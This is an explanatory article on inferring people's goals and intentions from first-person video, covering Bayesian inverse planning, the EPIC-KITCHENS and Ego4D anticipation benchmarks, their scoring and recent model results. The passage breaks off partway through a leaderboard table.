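# Inferring goals and intentions from video of everyday human activity

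## What has to be inferred: actions, goals, intentions and preferences

Goal inference from video means working out what a person is trying to achieve from a recording of their behaviour. It overlaps with computer vision, which began with naming the objects and movements in a picture, and cognitive science, which studies how people infer one another's purposes. Much current research uses egocentric video, which is recorded by a camera that a person wears on the head, on the chest or in a pair of glasses. The footage shows roughly what that person, called the camera wearer, sees. Researchers give an AI model part of a recording and ask what the wearer is doing, what will happen next, or what the action is for.

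Part of the interest is commercial. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, starts from the idea of smart glasses that would infer what help the wearer wants, mostly without being asked. A more ambitious idea is that machines could learn human preferences in general by watching people in everyday life. Judging either project requires distinguishing several things that papers in the field often call "intent".

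### Four questions about a kettle

A person comes into a kitchen and fills a kettle. The easiest question is what the person is doing, because the hand, tap, kettle and running water are all visible. Answering it is called action recognition, and researchers usually write the answer as an action label made of a verb and a noun, such as "fill kettle". EPIC-KITCHENS-100, one of the standard datasets, has 89,977 segments labelled this way, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026).

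Predicting what the person will do next is harder, because the video doesn't show it yet. Predicting an action before any of it is visible is called action anticipation. In *Predicting the Future from First Person (Egocentric) Vision*, Rodin, Furnari and colleagues (2021) found that papers had used the term for actions already under way, in the near future and in the distant future. They proposed keeping it for the short term. In their example, a cook has cut the vegetables and has water boiling. Predicting that the vegetables will go into the pan is anticipation, but predicting that someone will eat soup looks much further ahead and needs a different name. In the kettle example, the person will probably switch it on in the next few seconds, but what they do over the next few minutes depends on what the hot water is for.

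A goal is the state of affairs a person is trying to bring about, such as a cup of tea being ready, a pan of pasta cooking, or a sink full of hot water for the dishes. Filling the kettle could serve any of these. An intention is a commitment to doing something for the sake of a goal, which is more than wanting the result. Two people in the kitchen may both want tea when only one of them has undertaken to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits the philosopher Michael Bratman, among others, with stressing this commitment. It also describes how intentions form chains, in which a person does one thing in order to do another. Someone might fill the kettle to boil water, boil water to make tea, and make tea to have something to offer a visitor. The question "What is the goal?" therefore has more than one right answer, some closer to the action than others,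 and anyone who marks answers has to decide how close to the action the accepted answer should be.

Philosophers also distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. In a case adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man paid to pump water into a house's cistern keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He knows that he will harm the people inside, but he neither intends nor wants to. Similarly, someone filling a kettle may use up the last of the filtered water, and a video will show both the full kettle and the empty jug. An observer who infers goals only from outcomes cannot tell which of the two the person wanted. Some intentions leave no visible trace at all, as when someone has decided to make tea at four o'clock but shows no sign of it at three.

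The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. A preference concerns what the person values or would choose across situations, beyond the goal of one episode. If someone makes tea when there is no coffee in the house, that is poor evidence that they prefer tea to coffee.

The relationship between these levels is many-to-many. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a head chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs, a step towards making both a frittata and a soufflé. One goal can also be reached through different movements. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes an experiment in which adults pulled a barbell-shaped toy apart with their hands. Children given a version too big for them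 to grip at the end clasped it between their knees and pulled. A system that had learned only to match movements would not recognize that the children had the same goal as the adults, or that people using a kettle, a saucepan and a microwave could all be making tea.

### Goal inference as Bayes' rule

If one action is compatible with several goals, the observer has to weigh them. Baker and colleagues, cognitive scientists at MIT, proposed that people do this by running a model of planning backwards. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it at reasonable cost. An observer who assumes that others plan in roughly this way can start from the actions and ask which goal would have made them likely. Bayes' rule gives the form:

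P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, how probable the goal was before the new evidence. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, how probable these actions would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To turn the proportions into probabilities, we multiply the prior by the likelihood for every candidate goal, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that they sum to one. In the full version, every term also depends on the environment, since a locked cupboard or a missing teapot changes what a sensible person would do.

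Suppose the kettle is now full, and an observer who knows the household assigns a probability of 0.5 to making tea, 0.3 to cooking pasta and 0.2 to washing up. The person then takes a mug from the shelf. People making tea nearly always do this at about this point, and people cooking pasta or washing up seldom do.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of taking a mug | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
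| Tea | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Pasta | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Washing up | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The products sum to 0.45, and 0.40 divided by 0.45 is about 0.89, so seeing the mug raises the probability of tea from 0.50 to about 0.89. But the prior matters as much as the mug. In a household that rarely drinks tea, with priors of 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38, the same mug raises the probability of tea only to about 0.30. Knowing a person's habits can therefore change the best inference from the same footage.

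Baker and colleagues use the same method to predict actions. They average the probability of each possible next action over the goals, weighting each goal by its posterior. If tea-makers reach for a tea bag next with probability 0.7 and the others never do, the predicted probability is 0.89 × 0.7, or about 0.62. Before the mug, it was 0.35. Goal inference helps here, but anticipation doesn't always require it. Switching the kettle on is likely whether the person wants tea, pasta or clean plates, so a model can predict it without inferring the goal.

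In this account, the likelihoods come from the cost assigned to each step the agent takes before reaching its goal. The agent tends to choose the course with the lowest total cost, and a parameter, β, sets how reliably it does so. When β is high, the agent almost always takes the best available action, and when β is low, it often departs from it. If the person fills the kettle and then walks out of the room, the simplest version of the model, with one fixed goal, can only treat this as noise. Baker and colleagues built two richer versions, one in which goals can change partway and one in which the person can have a subgoal along the route, such as fetching the milk from the doorstep. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three marked places and rated how likely each place was to be its goal. The version with changeable goals predicted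 the ratings better than the other versions and a simple rule based only on the latest movement.

That is decent evidence about how people reason in mazes, but the experimenters supplied the three candidate goals and the cost of every step. Someone watching a person in a kitchen is given neither. Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed because the data alone do not determine an answer, so the observer needs strong prior knowledge of what people are likely to want. The AI models that researchers now test on egocentric video get much of that knowledge from their training data and rarely compute the formula explicitly, but the formula still fairly describes what a good answer has to combine.

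Even a perfectly calculated probability of 0.89 for tea would leave open whether the person likes tea, is making it for a guest, or has given up coffee on a doctor's orders. Baker and colleagues sketch a wider scheme in which preferences apply across situations while a person forms new goals for each one, but they left its formal treatment to later work. *Preferences* describes the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preference by choice alone, with no mention of mental states. A camera could in principle record preference defined this way, but economists have largely not followed Samuelson. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from behaviour to a reward function (a rule that gives each state or action a number) that would explain it. It has the same difficulty separating a liking for tea from other reasons for making it. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative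 theory of mind* reports that inverse planning models can closely match how observers infer beliefs and preferences from actions, though those observers may themselves be wrong about why a person acted.

### Why researchers put the camera on the wearer

A head-mounted camera misses most of the person and room that a wall-mounted camera would show, but it gives a close view of the hands and whatever they hold, and it moves with the wearer's attention. Rodin and colleagues consider this movement the main attraction because the wearer's intentions and activities usually drive it, so the framing is itself a clue. For example, when the wearer glances at a mug shelf, the shelf comes into view before either hand moves.

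First-person video has considerable drawbacks. Heads turn quickly and blur the picture, and objects leave the frame and come back. In a survey of egocentric vision, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) call occlusion the most prominent difficulty, since a hand reaching for an object may hide it completely at the moment that matters. They also consider the available footage too limited for training large models. Ego4D, the largest collection they list, holds 3,670 hours.

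### What a model receives, and how researchers score its answers

The systems under test are mostly vision-language models, which take images or video frames together with text and answer in text. Along with a question, they generally receive a small number of still frames, usually taken from the video at even intervals, rather than continuous video. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 frames in its controlled comparisons. For an eight-second clip, that is about one frame every half second, which is enough to follow a hand moving to a tap.

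Sampling 16 frames from a five-minute video gives roughly one every twenty seconds. The average action in the kitchen recordings of *HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025) lasts two seconds, so an action of that length has about one chance in ten of appearing in a frame. The mug could come off the shelf between two frames. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) suggests that video models gained little from longer clips because they received the same number of frames, spread more thinly. A wrong answer about a goal may reflect missing evidence more than poor reasoning, and the score does not show which.

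Scoring takes one of two forms. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks from a short list that holds one correct answer and several wrong options, called distractors. Marking is simple, and random guessing gets a known average score, 25% with four options. Almost all the difficulty is in choosing the distractors. If the options for the kettle are "make tea", "mend a bicycle" and "walk the dog", a high score shows only that the model recognised a kitchen. A cue that lets a model answer correctly without the inference the test was meant to measure is called a shortcut. Distractors can also be too close to the correct answer, since "make a hot drink" may be just as true as "make tea". Veerabadran and colleagues draw their distractors from the other goals in their dataset and write two questions for each recording, one with similar goals as distractors and one with dissimilar goals.

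The alternative is to let the model answer in its own words. Exact matching would mark "brew some tea" wrong when the reference answer is "make tea", so researchers use a model judge, a language model that compares each free-text answer with the reference. The judge in Veerabadran and colleagues' study gives 1 for a very relevant goal, 0.5 for a borderline one and 0 for an irrelevant one. The main judge in *EgoIntent* scores agreement in meaning from 0 to 100. Free text is closer to real use, because smart glasses would have to infer a goal without being given four options, but it makes the result depend on how lenient the judge is. If the reference answer is "make tea", then "make coffee" may deserve half credit when the device only has to offer to set a timer, but it is wrong as a claim about what the person wanted.

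### Where the correct answer comes from

Both formats need a reference answer. For anticipation, the rest of the recording provides it by showing, for example, whether the person switched the kettle on. A sensible guess can still be marked wrong, and Pan and colleagues record plausible alternatives beside the action that followed. No frame of the video shows a goal itself, so someone or something has to supply it, and researchers have used several sources.

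- The wearer can report it. Perrett and colleagues asked participants to watch their own kitchen recordings afterwards and narrate what they were doing, how and why.
- A script can fix it in advance. Veerabadran and colleagues had participants act out 165 scenarios, each with a goal attached. In one, a person puts an object in the recycling bin with a different item waiting, and the goal is to look up whether that item is recyclable.
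- An annotator can judge it from the video, as in *EgoIntent*, where annotators wrote the purpose of each short step and reviewers then checked their work.
- A language model can write it. For *EgoToM*, GPT-4 Turbo read other people's written narrations of each recording, including the part after the moment in question, and stated the wearer's goal from those.

A model's agreement with a label means something different for each of these sources. The wearer is the only one with first-hand knowledge, though a reason they give while watching the recording may be a reconstruction. A script removes doubt about the assigned goal, but the researchers chose that goal, so a correct answer reveals little about what the participant would have wanted on an ordinary day. An annotator is in much the same position as the model under test, with a better view of the recording. Agreement with an annotator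 means that the model interprets the scene as a careful person would, but both can be mistaken. A language model working from narrations has the benefit of hindsight but lacks whatever the narrators left out. Li and colleagues concede in *EgoToM* that there is no accurate text description of mental states that nobody observed. Veerabadran and colleagues turned to scripts partly because, in their view, existing datasets such as Ego4D lack a source of true goals.

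## EPIC-KITCHENS: predicting the next kitchen action

In EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person kitchen recordings, the camera wearers supplied the labels. Zamani and Ziaeetabar count it and Ego4D as the two benchmarks behind nearly all work on the field's core tasks. The dataset's creators asked the wearers to describe their actions, although the wearers knew best what they were trying to do and could have recorded their goals. The standard test built on those descriptions involves predicting only the next action.

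### How kitchen visits became labels

For *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) recruited 32 volunteers in Bristol, Toronto, Catania and Seattle. Each wore a head-mounted GoPro camera on every visit to their own kitchen for three consecutive days, starting the recording just before going in. They were alone, unpaid and free to cook what they liked. Participants in earlier first-person datasets had mostly been told which actions to perform, and people following instructions tend to go through the steps in order. These volunteers searched for things, changed their minds and washed a few dishes in the middle of cooking. Their 55 hours of video are now known as EPIC-KITCHENS-55.

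After finishing all their recordings, the participants watched them and described the actions aloud, like live commentary. They could choose their own words but were asked to use the present tense and a verb with an object, such as "wash carrot", and to join simultaneous actions with "and", as in "hold mug and pour water". Online workers transcribed the speech and translated it where necessary, and four annotators marked the start and end of each action.

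Damen and colleagues chose this method because participants were the best qualified to label their own activity, and they wrote that the narrations reflect "true intention". That seems too strong, because a participant who followed the instructions would say "pour water into kettle" whether the water was for tea or pasta.

Two years later, 16 of the original volunteers recorded more footage, eight of them in new homes, and five new people joined. This brought the collection, now called EPIC-KITCHENS-100, to 100 hours from 37 people in 45 kitchens. The researchers also let participants pause the video to narrate it. Previously, participants had described one action while watching the next, and they missed many short ones. In two stretches of equal length from the same participant, the old method produced 20 actions and the new one 56. The full dataset has 89,977 action segments, about one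 every four seconds.

To turn free speech into labels, software picked out the verbs and nouns, and the researchers grouped words with similar meanings. "Take", "grab" and "fetch" share a verb class, and "cup" and "mug" share a noun class. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 has 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes. For the 2018 version, the researchers kept only the first verb and the first noun of each phrase, so "hold mug and pour water" became "hold mug".

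This conversion loses much of what the narrations revealed about purpose. "Pour water into kettle" becomes "pour water", which drops the destination that hints at what the water is for. The labels also don't record that taking a mug and opening the fridge for milk were both for the same drink, while rinsing a plate in between had another purpose. Damen and colleagues did ask for one sentence per recording about the overall goal or activity, but they left these sentences out of the action classes, and an anticipation model never has to predict them.

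In the first narrations, participants mentioned opening things more often than closing them. Damen and colleagues attributed this to narrators having already shifted their attention to the next goal.

Other commonly used kitchen datasets are smaller or more controlled. EGTEA Gaze+ has 10,325 action segments from 32 people wearing eye-tracking glasses, all in one kitchen. Breakfast and 50 Salads are filmed from a third-person view. Breakfast shows 52 people preparing breakfast dishes in 18 kitchens, and 50 Salads shows 25 people making salads in one. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023) presents EPIC-KITCHENS as a response to earlier first-person datasets, whose small scale and single settings made it hard to train large models or apply them to new people and places.

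### One second before the action

Suppose a camera wearer switches on a kettle 40 seconds into a recording. In the anticipation task, the video given to the model stops at 39 seconds. Designers decide how much of the earlier footage to use, and recent entrants use the last four seconds. The model then scores every verb, every noun and many verb-noun pairs. The reference answer is "turn on" for the verb, "kettle" for the noun and the two together for the action.

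The organisers set the end of each clip by counting back from a labelled action, so the model never has to determine whether anything is about to happen, which smart glasses in ordinary use would have to do. A new action starts every four seconds on average and often overlaps the one before, so the last frames usually show a closely related step.

The task was still very hard for the models of 2018. Damen and colleagues' best baseline ranked the correct action first in 6.0% of cases in kitchens that also appeared in the training data, and in 2.4% of cases in new kitchens. It predicted "put" too often, tending to do so once someone had picked up an object. Damen and colleagues thought that avoiding this error would require a longer-term understanding of the goal.

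The same model scored much higher on verbs, with the correct verb among its top five predictions in 76.6% of cases in familiar kitchens. But a baseline that ignored the video and always predicted the most frequent verbs reached 70.2% on the recognition task in the same kitchens. Everyday cooking consists largely of taking, putting, opening, closing and washing. In EPIC-KITCHENS-100, 11 of the 97 verb classes account for about four fifths of the training examples.

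The organisers therefore adopted class-mean top-5 recall as the main score. For each class, they calculate the share of test cases in which the correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring predictions, then average these shares, giving each class equal weight. Suppose a test has 90 cases of "pour water" and 10 of "peel ginger", and the model's top five include the correct action in 81 of the first and 1 of the second. The model succeeds in 82% of cases overall, but its recall is 90% for pouring water and 10% for peeling ginger, so its class-mean recall is 50%.

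Class averaging removes most of the reward for predicting only the common actions, but it also makes the score depend heavily on rare ones. A class with a single test case contributes either 0% or 100%, and counts as much as a class with hundreds.

### From recurrent networks to V-JEPA 2

The baseline for EPIC-KITCHENS-100 was the rolling-unrolling LSTM. It used two LSTMs, neural networks that process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. The "rolling" one summarised the video so far, and the "unrolling" one continued from that summary through the unseen interval before the action. The baseline predicted nouns better than verbs and did poorly on rare classes. The Anticipative Video Transformer, from 2021, replaced the step-by-step summary with attention, a mechanism that lets the representation of each frame draw directly on all the earlier ones. It also learned to predict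 the features of upcoming frames, which are the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images.

Feature prediction is the central idea of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. During training, they cut each clip into small patches, remove some of them, and have the model predict the features of the missing patches from the rest. In simplified form, training minimises

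‖ P(E(x), m) − Ē(y) ‖₁

Here y is the complete clip and x is the clip with patches missing. The encoder E turns the visible patches into features, and the predictor P uses these and the positions m of the missing patches to estimate the missing features. The targets come from Ē, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the total absolute difference over the missing patches only. If training could freely adjust both the predictions and the targets, the model could reach zero error by giving every clip the same features. The slowly updated copy is meant to prevent this.

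A model that predicts features instead of pixels does not have to reproduce details that nobody could foresee. In a kitchen, predicting that a hand will reach the tap is much more useful than predicting exactly how the water will splash.

For anticipation, Assran and colleagues freeze the whole model. They pass 32 frames, covering four seconds, through the encoder, and the predictor then estimates the features of a frame one second after the clip ends. A small network called a probe receives both sets of features and produces separate scores for verbs, nouns and actions. Only the probe learns from the kitchen labels, so the result mainly measures what the frozen features already contain. Some of those features may reflect earlier training on similar video, however, because Assran and colleagues selected part of the model's training video to resemble several datasets, including the training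 portion of EPIC-KITCHENS.

The scores below are class-mean top-5 recall on the validation set, a publicly labeled part of the dataset that researchers use to compare versions of a model.

| Model | Parameters | Verb | Noun | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InAViT | 160 million | 51.9 | 52.0 | 25.8 |
| PlausiVL | 8 billion | 55.6 | 54.2 | 27.6 |
| V-JEPA 2, small | 300 million | 57.8 | 53.8 | 32.7 |
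| V-JEPA 2, medium | 600 million | 59.2 | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| V-JEPA 2, large | 1 billion | 61.2 | 55.7 | 38.0 |
| V-JEPA 2, large, higher resolution | 1 billion | 63.6 | 57.1 | 39.7 |

InAViT explicitly models the contact between hands and objects, and PlausiVL uses a large language model. Even the smallest V-JEPA 2 beat both on actions, and the best version improved on PlausiVL by 12.1 points. Assran and colleagues describe the gain with model size as linear, but their figures look more like diminishing returns. Going from 300 to 600 million parameters added 3.8 points, and going from 600 million to a billion added 1.5. The best version scored 39.7, so the correct action was missing from its top five predictions about 60% of the time, averaged over classes.

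Some of the errors are sensible. In one example, the wearer was about to handle a packet of tea, and the model's predictions included "close door" and "put down spices package", which fit the scene but not the object. In another, it correctly ranked "wash sink" first, and its other predictions included "turn on water" and "rinse sponge", the action already under way. Performance fell sharply when Assran and colleagues extended the gap from one second to two, four and ten. They also point out that the model can't predict actions absent from the training data, because its list of labels is fixed, and that good results in kitchens don't establish how it would do elsewhere.

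Assran and colleagues also trained the probe on the encoder's features alone, on the predictor's alone, and on both. The encoder's features, which describe the visible clip, were competitive on their own. Adding the predictor's features, which describe the predicted future, brought a small but consistent gain, but the predictor's features alone did much worse. They concluded that naming an action that starts in a second depends mostly on understanding the current scene, and much less on forecasting.

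### The 2026 challenge

The organisers also run a public competition with hidden test labels. The 2026 round was part of CVPR's *Third Joint Egocentric Vision (EgoVis) Workshop* on 3 June. Both leading entries put new probes on a frozen V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (*JFAA*, 2026) report first place with an action score of 27.95. They trained 20 versions of the probe with different settings, kept the best at each stage of training, and combined predictions from several stages. Because the best stage for verbs was not the best for nouns or actions, they chose and weighted the three sets of predictions separately. Wang and Xu (*TAP-JEPA*, 2026) came second with 27.91. They averaged eight probes at each stage, then combined the last nine stages. They also trained on most of the validation set, which Chu and colleagues used only to choose among versions.

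Both reports reproduce the same leaderboard from the official server, although Wang and Xu's caption calls it the 2025 open testing phase. Its top five entries were:

| Entry | Verb | Noun | Action | Action, new participants | Action, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFAA | 49.22 | 52.02 | 27.95 | 30.90 | 21.65 |
| TAP-JEPA | 49.19 | 51.97 | 27.91 | 30.93 | 21.60 |
| abardes (username) | 49.56 | 48.57 | 25.05 | 26.95 | 19.16 |
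| InAViT team | 49.14 | 49.97 | 23.75 | 23.49 | 18.11 |
| OA-OAD | 51.57 | 45.97 | 22.96 | 16.71 | 19.24 |

The 0.04-point gap between first and second is too small to show that either method is better. The verb scores are more informative, with the fifth-placed entry scoring highest and JFAA almost level with the InAViT team. JFAA's advantage is in naming objects and pairing them with the right verbs, and it is largest for participants who were not in the training data. This fits Zamani and Ziaeetabar's conclusion that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions or intent.

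The winning score of 27.95 is not directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's 39.7, because the first comes from the hidden test set and the second from the validation set. Chu and colleagues' own system scored 39.6 on the validation set. The hidden test set contains only the later recordings, including some from three people who do not appear in the training data. The lead over other methods is a fairer comparison, and it also shrank, from V-JEPA 2's 13.9 points over InAViT on the validation set to JFAA's 4.2 over the InAViT team on the hidden test. That team may have entered a different version from the published one, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the improvement on the validation set did not carry over to new recordings.

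The reports' failure examples show two kinds of error. JFAA predicted the wrong object at a sink, "wash plate" when the wearer was about to wash a cloth. TAP-JEPA predicted "take onion" when the wearer was about to cut the onion. Wang and Xu note that the onion was plainly visible but the frames did not yet show what the wearer would do with it. A sharper picture might correct the first error but would not necessarily help with the second.

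### Whether repeated answers reveal uncertainty

When the next action is unclear, a useful system would indicate that its prediction is uncertain. One popular way to estimate a vision-language model's uncertainty is to give it the same prompt several times and compare the answers. The more the answers agree, the more confident the model is supposed to be. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examined this method by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each clip five times, with some randomness in its output, and requesting ten ranked next actions each time.

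They merged the five lists in three ways. The first takes a majority vote at each rank and uses the share of lists that agree as the confidence. The second weights those votes by the confidence score the model outputs with each action. The third counts how often one action ranks above another across the lists and converts the counts into probabilities that add up to one.

Du and colleagues judged the results by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. Predictions made with 70% confidence add no error if 70% of them are correct.

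Gemini did poorly at the task itself. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100, its first answer was correct about 3% of the time, and the correct action was among its ten answers 11% to 12% of the time. On EGTEA Gaze+, the figures were about 16% for the first answer and 40% to 49% for all ten. These scores aren't comparable with V-JEPA 2's, because Du and colleagues did not average by class and did not train Gemini on the datasets' labels.

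Merging repeated lists made the confidence in the first answer less well calibrated. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100, the calibration error was about 0.25 for a single list and about 0.60 to 0.64 for the merged lists. With so few correct answers, an error of 0.60 under majority voting implies that, on average, about three of the five lists agreed on the first action, even though that action was usually wrong.

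For the full set of ten actions, the pairwise method had an error of 0.027 on EPIC-KITCHENS-100 and 0.387 on EGTEA Gaze+. The gap arises mostly because Du and colleagues define confidence in the set as the average confidence of its ten actions. Since the pairwise probabilities add up to one, that average cannot exceed 0.1. This is close to the true rate on EPIC-KITCHENS-100, where the set contains the correct action 12% of the time, but far from it on EGTEA Gaze+, where the figure is 49%. The low error on EPIC-KITCHENS-100 is therefore almost no evidence that the model can estimate its own uncertainty.

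The choice of method can change what a robot would do. In one example, the wearer was about to close a fridge, and the system could act only on predictions with a confidence of at least 0.39. Majority voting left three candidates, including the correct one. The weighted vote left only "close fridge", the pairwise method left only "remove food", and a single list left nothing. Du and colleagues found that raising the threshold on the pairwise confidences separated better predictions from worse ones. These confidences can't be read as probabilities, but they might still help a robot decide when to wait.

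The study covers one lightweight model and simulated decisions, so a stronger model might do better. A more basic problem is that agreement among repeated answers measures how consistent the model is rather than how predictable the person is. A model that always predicted "put down" would show perfect agreement on every clip, including those in which the wearer could reasonably do six different things.

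### Why a perfect score is out of reach

Suppose the wearer has just filled a kettle, and that in situations that look exactly like this one, people next turn off the tap 40% of the time, switch on the kettle 20%, take a mug 12%, open a cupboard 10%, open the fridge 8% and do something else 10%. A model that had these exact frequencies and listed the five named actions would still miss one time in ten, and no model could do better unless the video contained some further clue. The true ceiling on accuracy for EPIC-KITCHENS is hard to calculate because nobody films the same moment many times and records what follows. *EgoIntent*, covered in a later section, includes human estimates of how often the next step is predictable.

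Because of class averaging, the list that scores best need not contain the five most likely actions. Each correct prediction raises a class's recall by one divided by the number of test cases in that class. Suppose "open drawer" has a 20% chance of coming next and 1,000 test cases, while "grate ginger" has a 2% chance and 10 test cases. Listing the drawer adds 0.2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0002, to its class's expected recall, while listing the ginger adds 0.02 ÷ 10, or 0.002, which is ten times as much. A model built only to maximize the score should therefore list the ginger, although the person is ten times as likely to open the drawer. That would usually be the wrong choice for a device meant to help someone cook.

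### Why a high score does not require a goal

The organisers expected models to reason about the sequence of actions so far, the objects in view and the wearer's possible goal. A model can do well using only the actions and objects. Damen and colleagues found that some verbs regularly follow others in the recordings, such as cutting after peeling and mixing after pouring. From these sequences alone, a model can predict that someone peeling a carrot will cut it, without information about whether the carrot is for soup or a salad.

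Allowing five predictions makes inferring a goal even less necessary. In the earlier kettle example, the likely goals were tea, pasta and washing up. A model could list "take mug", "take pan" and "take sponge" and be counted correct in all three cases without favouring any goal. The one-second gap also reduces the need to infer a goal, since a hand is often already moving towards the object one second before the action starts.

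V-JEPA 2 and its successors may still have some representation of goals. Features that capture a kitchen scene well may also capture the difference between making tea and washing up, and that difference might contribute to the predictions. The benchmark score can't show whether it does, but a more selective test could. Researchers could take clips that look nearly the same up to the cut but come from recordings with different goals, and check whether the model's first prediction changes with the goal. They could sort the recordings using the sentences about overall goals that Damen and colleagues collected, at least where one goal covers the whole visit. The test would reveal more if the model had to predict several minutes ahead, because the hand's current movement would no longer indicate the answer and the person's actions would depend much more on what they are making.

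## Ego4D: predicting long sequences of actions and labelling goals

Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, includes a standard test of long-range prediction in which a model must predict the camera wearer's next twenty actions. If inferring goals helps prediction at all, it should help here, because the later actions depend on the goal much more than the first does. Researchers have since labelled goals directly in the same footage.

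### Who acted and who described it

*Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) describes 3,670 hours of video from 931 camera wearers at 74 locations in nine countries. *The Ego4D Dataset*, a web page by one of the creators, gives the number of wearers as 923. The activities include cooking, card games, carpentry, bicycle repair and making bricks by hand.

Each research team recruited its own participants, and recording conditions varied in ways that affected participants' goals. The University of Bristol asked people to record at least two hours across four kinds of activity and encouraged them to choose things they did anyway. Carnegie Mellon University recorded carpenters, mechanics and landscapers. Meta recorded 400 hours in staged apartments and shops, where 206 people went through everyday tasks as naturally as they could. One task was paying fake bills. Someone doing this makes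 the same movements as when paying a real bill, but has no debt to settle and is mainly trying to complete the session.

In EPIC-KITCHENS, the wearers described their own actions, but for Ego4D, Grauman and colleagues had other people do this. Two narrators separately watched each five-minute clip and wrote a short sentence for each thing the wearer did. They were told to imagine being on the phone with a friend who couldn't see the video and telling them everything that was happening.

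Having two narrators makes it less likely that an action goes unmentioned, but neither knew why the wearer was acting. A narrator could see that "C fills the kettle", where C is the camera wearer, but would be guessing if they wrote "C makes tea for a visitor" unless the visitor appeared in the video. Later question sets built on these narrations, such as *EgoToM*, don't record the wearer's actual reasons either.

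### Twenty actions and five attempts

The forecasting part of Ego4D now has 3,472 annotated clips, or 243 hours, labelled with 117 verbs and 521 nouns. A model receives eight consecutive video segments, each containing one action, and predicts the next twenty actions in order, but not when they will happen. Because the future is uncertain, the model may submit five different sequences and is scored only on the best one.

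The score is an edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn the predicted sequence into the actual one. The allowed changes are inserting an action, deleting one, replacing one, and swapping two neighbours. Dividing by the length of the actual sequence gives a number that is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 if every position needs an edit. Here is a case with four actions:

| Predicted | Actual | Edit |
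|---|---|---|
| take cup | take cup | none |
| open tap | | delete |
| fill cup | fill cup | none |
| close tap | close tap | none |
| | drink | insert |

Two edits divided by four actions gives 0.5. Comparing the sequences position by position would have given a worse score, since only "take cup" is in the right place. Edit distance gives credit for predicting the right actions in the right order, even if an extra action shifts the later ones out of position.

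Researchers calculate separate distances for verbs, nouns and whole actions. An action matches only if its verb and noun are both right, so the action distance can never be lower than either of the others. Grauman and colleagues' baseline had an action distance of 0.943 on the test set, compared with 0.959 for repeating the current action. Over twenty actions, that difference is about a third of an edit.

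As in EPIC-KITCHENS, five attempts let a model cover several goals without choosing between them. This is still a stricter test than listing five possible next actions, because each sequence has to stay coherent for some time. Some of the error is unavoidable, because a sequence of twenty actions includes many points where the next step is uncertain. Pan and colleagues found that several futures were reasonable for 32.8% of the short steps in *EgoIntent* and that another 29.1% were not reliably predictable.

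### Why infer an intention first?

The case for inferring an intention before predicting actions extends Baker and colleagues' averaging over goals from one action to a whole sequence. With g for a possible goal:

P(next 20 actions | video) = Σ P(next 20 actions | g, video) × P(g | video)

Predicting actions from a goal should keep the sequence consistent, because a model that chooses each action only to fit the previous few can drift from taking a tea bag to draining pasta.

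But the model infers the goal from the same video, so this step adds no new evidence about the wearer. A sufficiently good predictor could get the same result without naming a goal. Any benefit must come from making the problem easier to learn, or from outside knowledge that the goal step adds, such as what a language model has learned about recipes.

ICVAE, an early intention-first system, based its predictions on a variable for the scenario and won the Ego4D long-term challenges of 2022. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026), this established that modelling intention explicitly improves long forecasts. A competition win is weak evidence for that, because rival entries differ in many other ways. A scenario is also only loosely an intention, since knowing that someone is cooking narrows down the next twenty actions but leaves open what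 they are cooking. The same paper objects that researchers usually reduce intention to a single hidden variable or a scenario label.

More recent systems express the intention in words. *Vision and Intention Boost Large Language Model in Long-Term Action Anticipation* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ICVL, in which a vision-language model describes in text what the camera wearer is trying to do, and the system uses that text to select relevant visual features. Long predictions can also include physically infeasible actions, such as draining pasta that was never put in the pan, and *FactCheck* (2026) checks for these.

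### The 2025 challenge winner, which had no intention step

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the winning entry in *Technical Report for Ego4D Long-Term Action Anticipation Challenge 2025*. Their system first names the eight observed actions, then passes the names as text, without the video, to Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters that they had trained further for this task. The same group later won the 2026 EPIC-KITCHENS round.

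The test-set distances of the top six teams were close (lower is better):

| Rank | Entry | Verb | Noun | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | iLearn2.0 (Chu and colleagues) | 0.6346 | 0.5986 | 0.8493 |
| 2 | 123456ABCD (EgoVideo) | 0.6354 | 0.6367 | 0.8504 |
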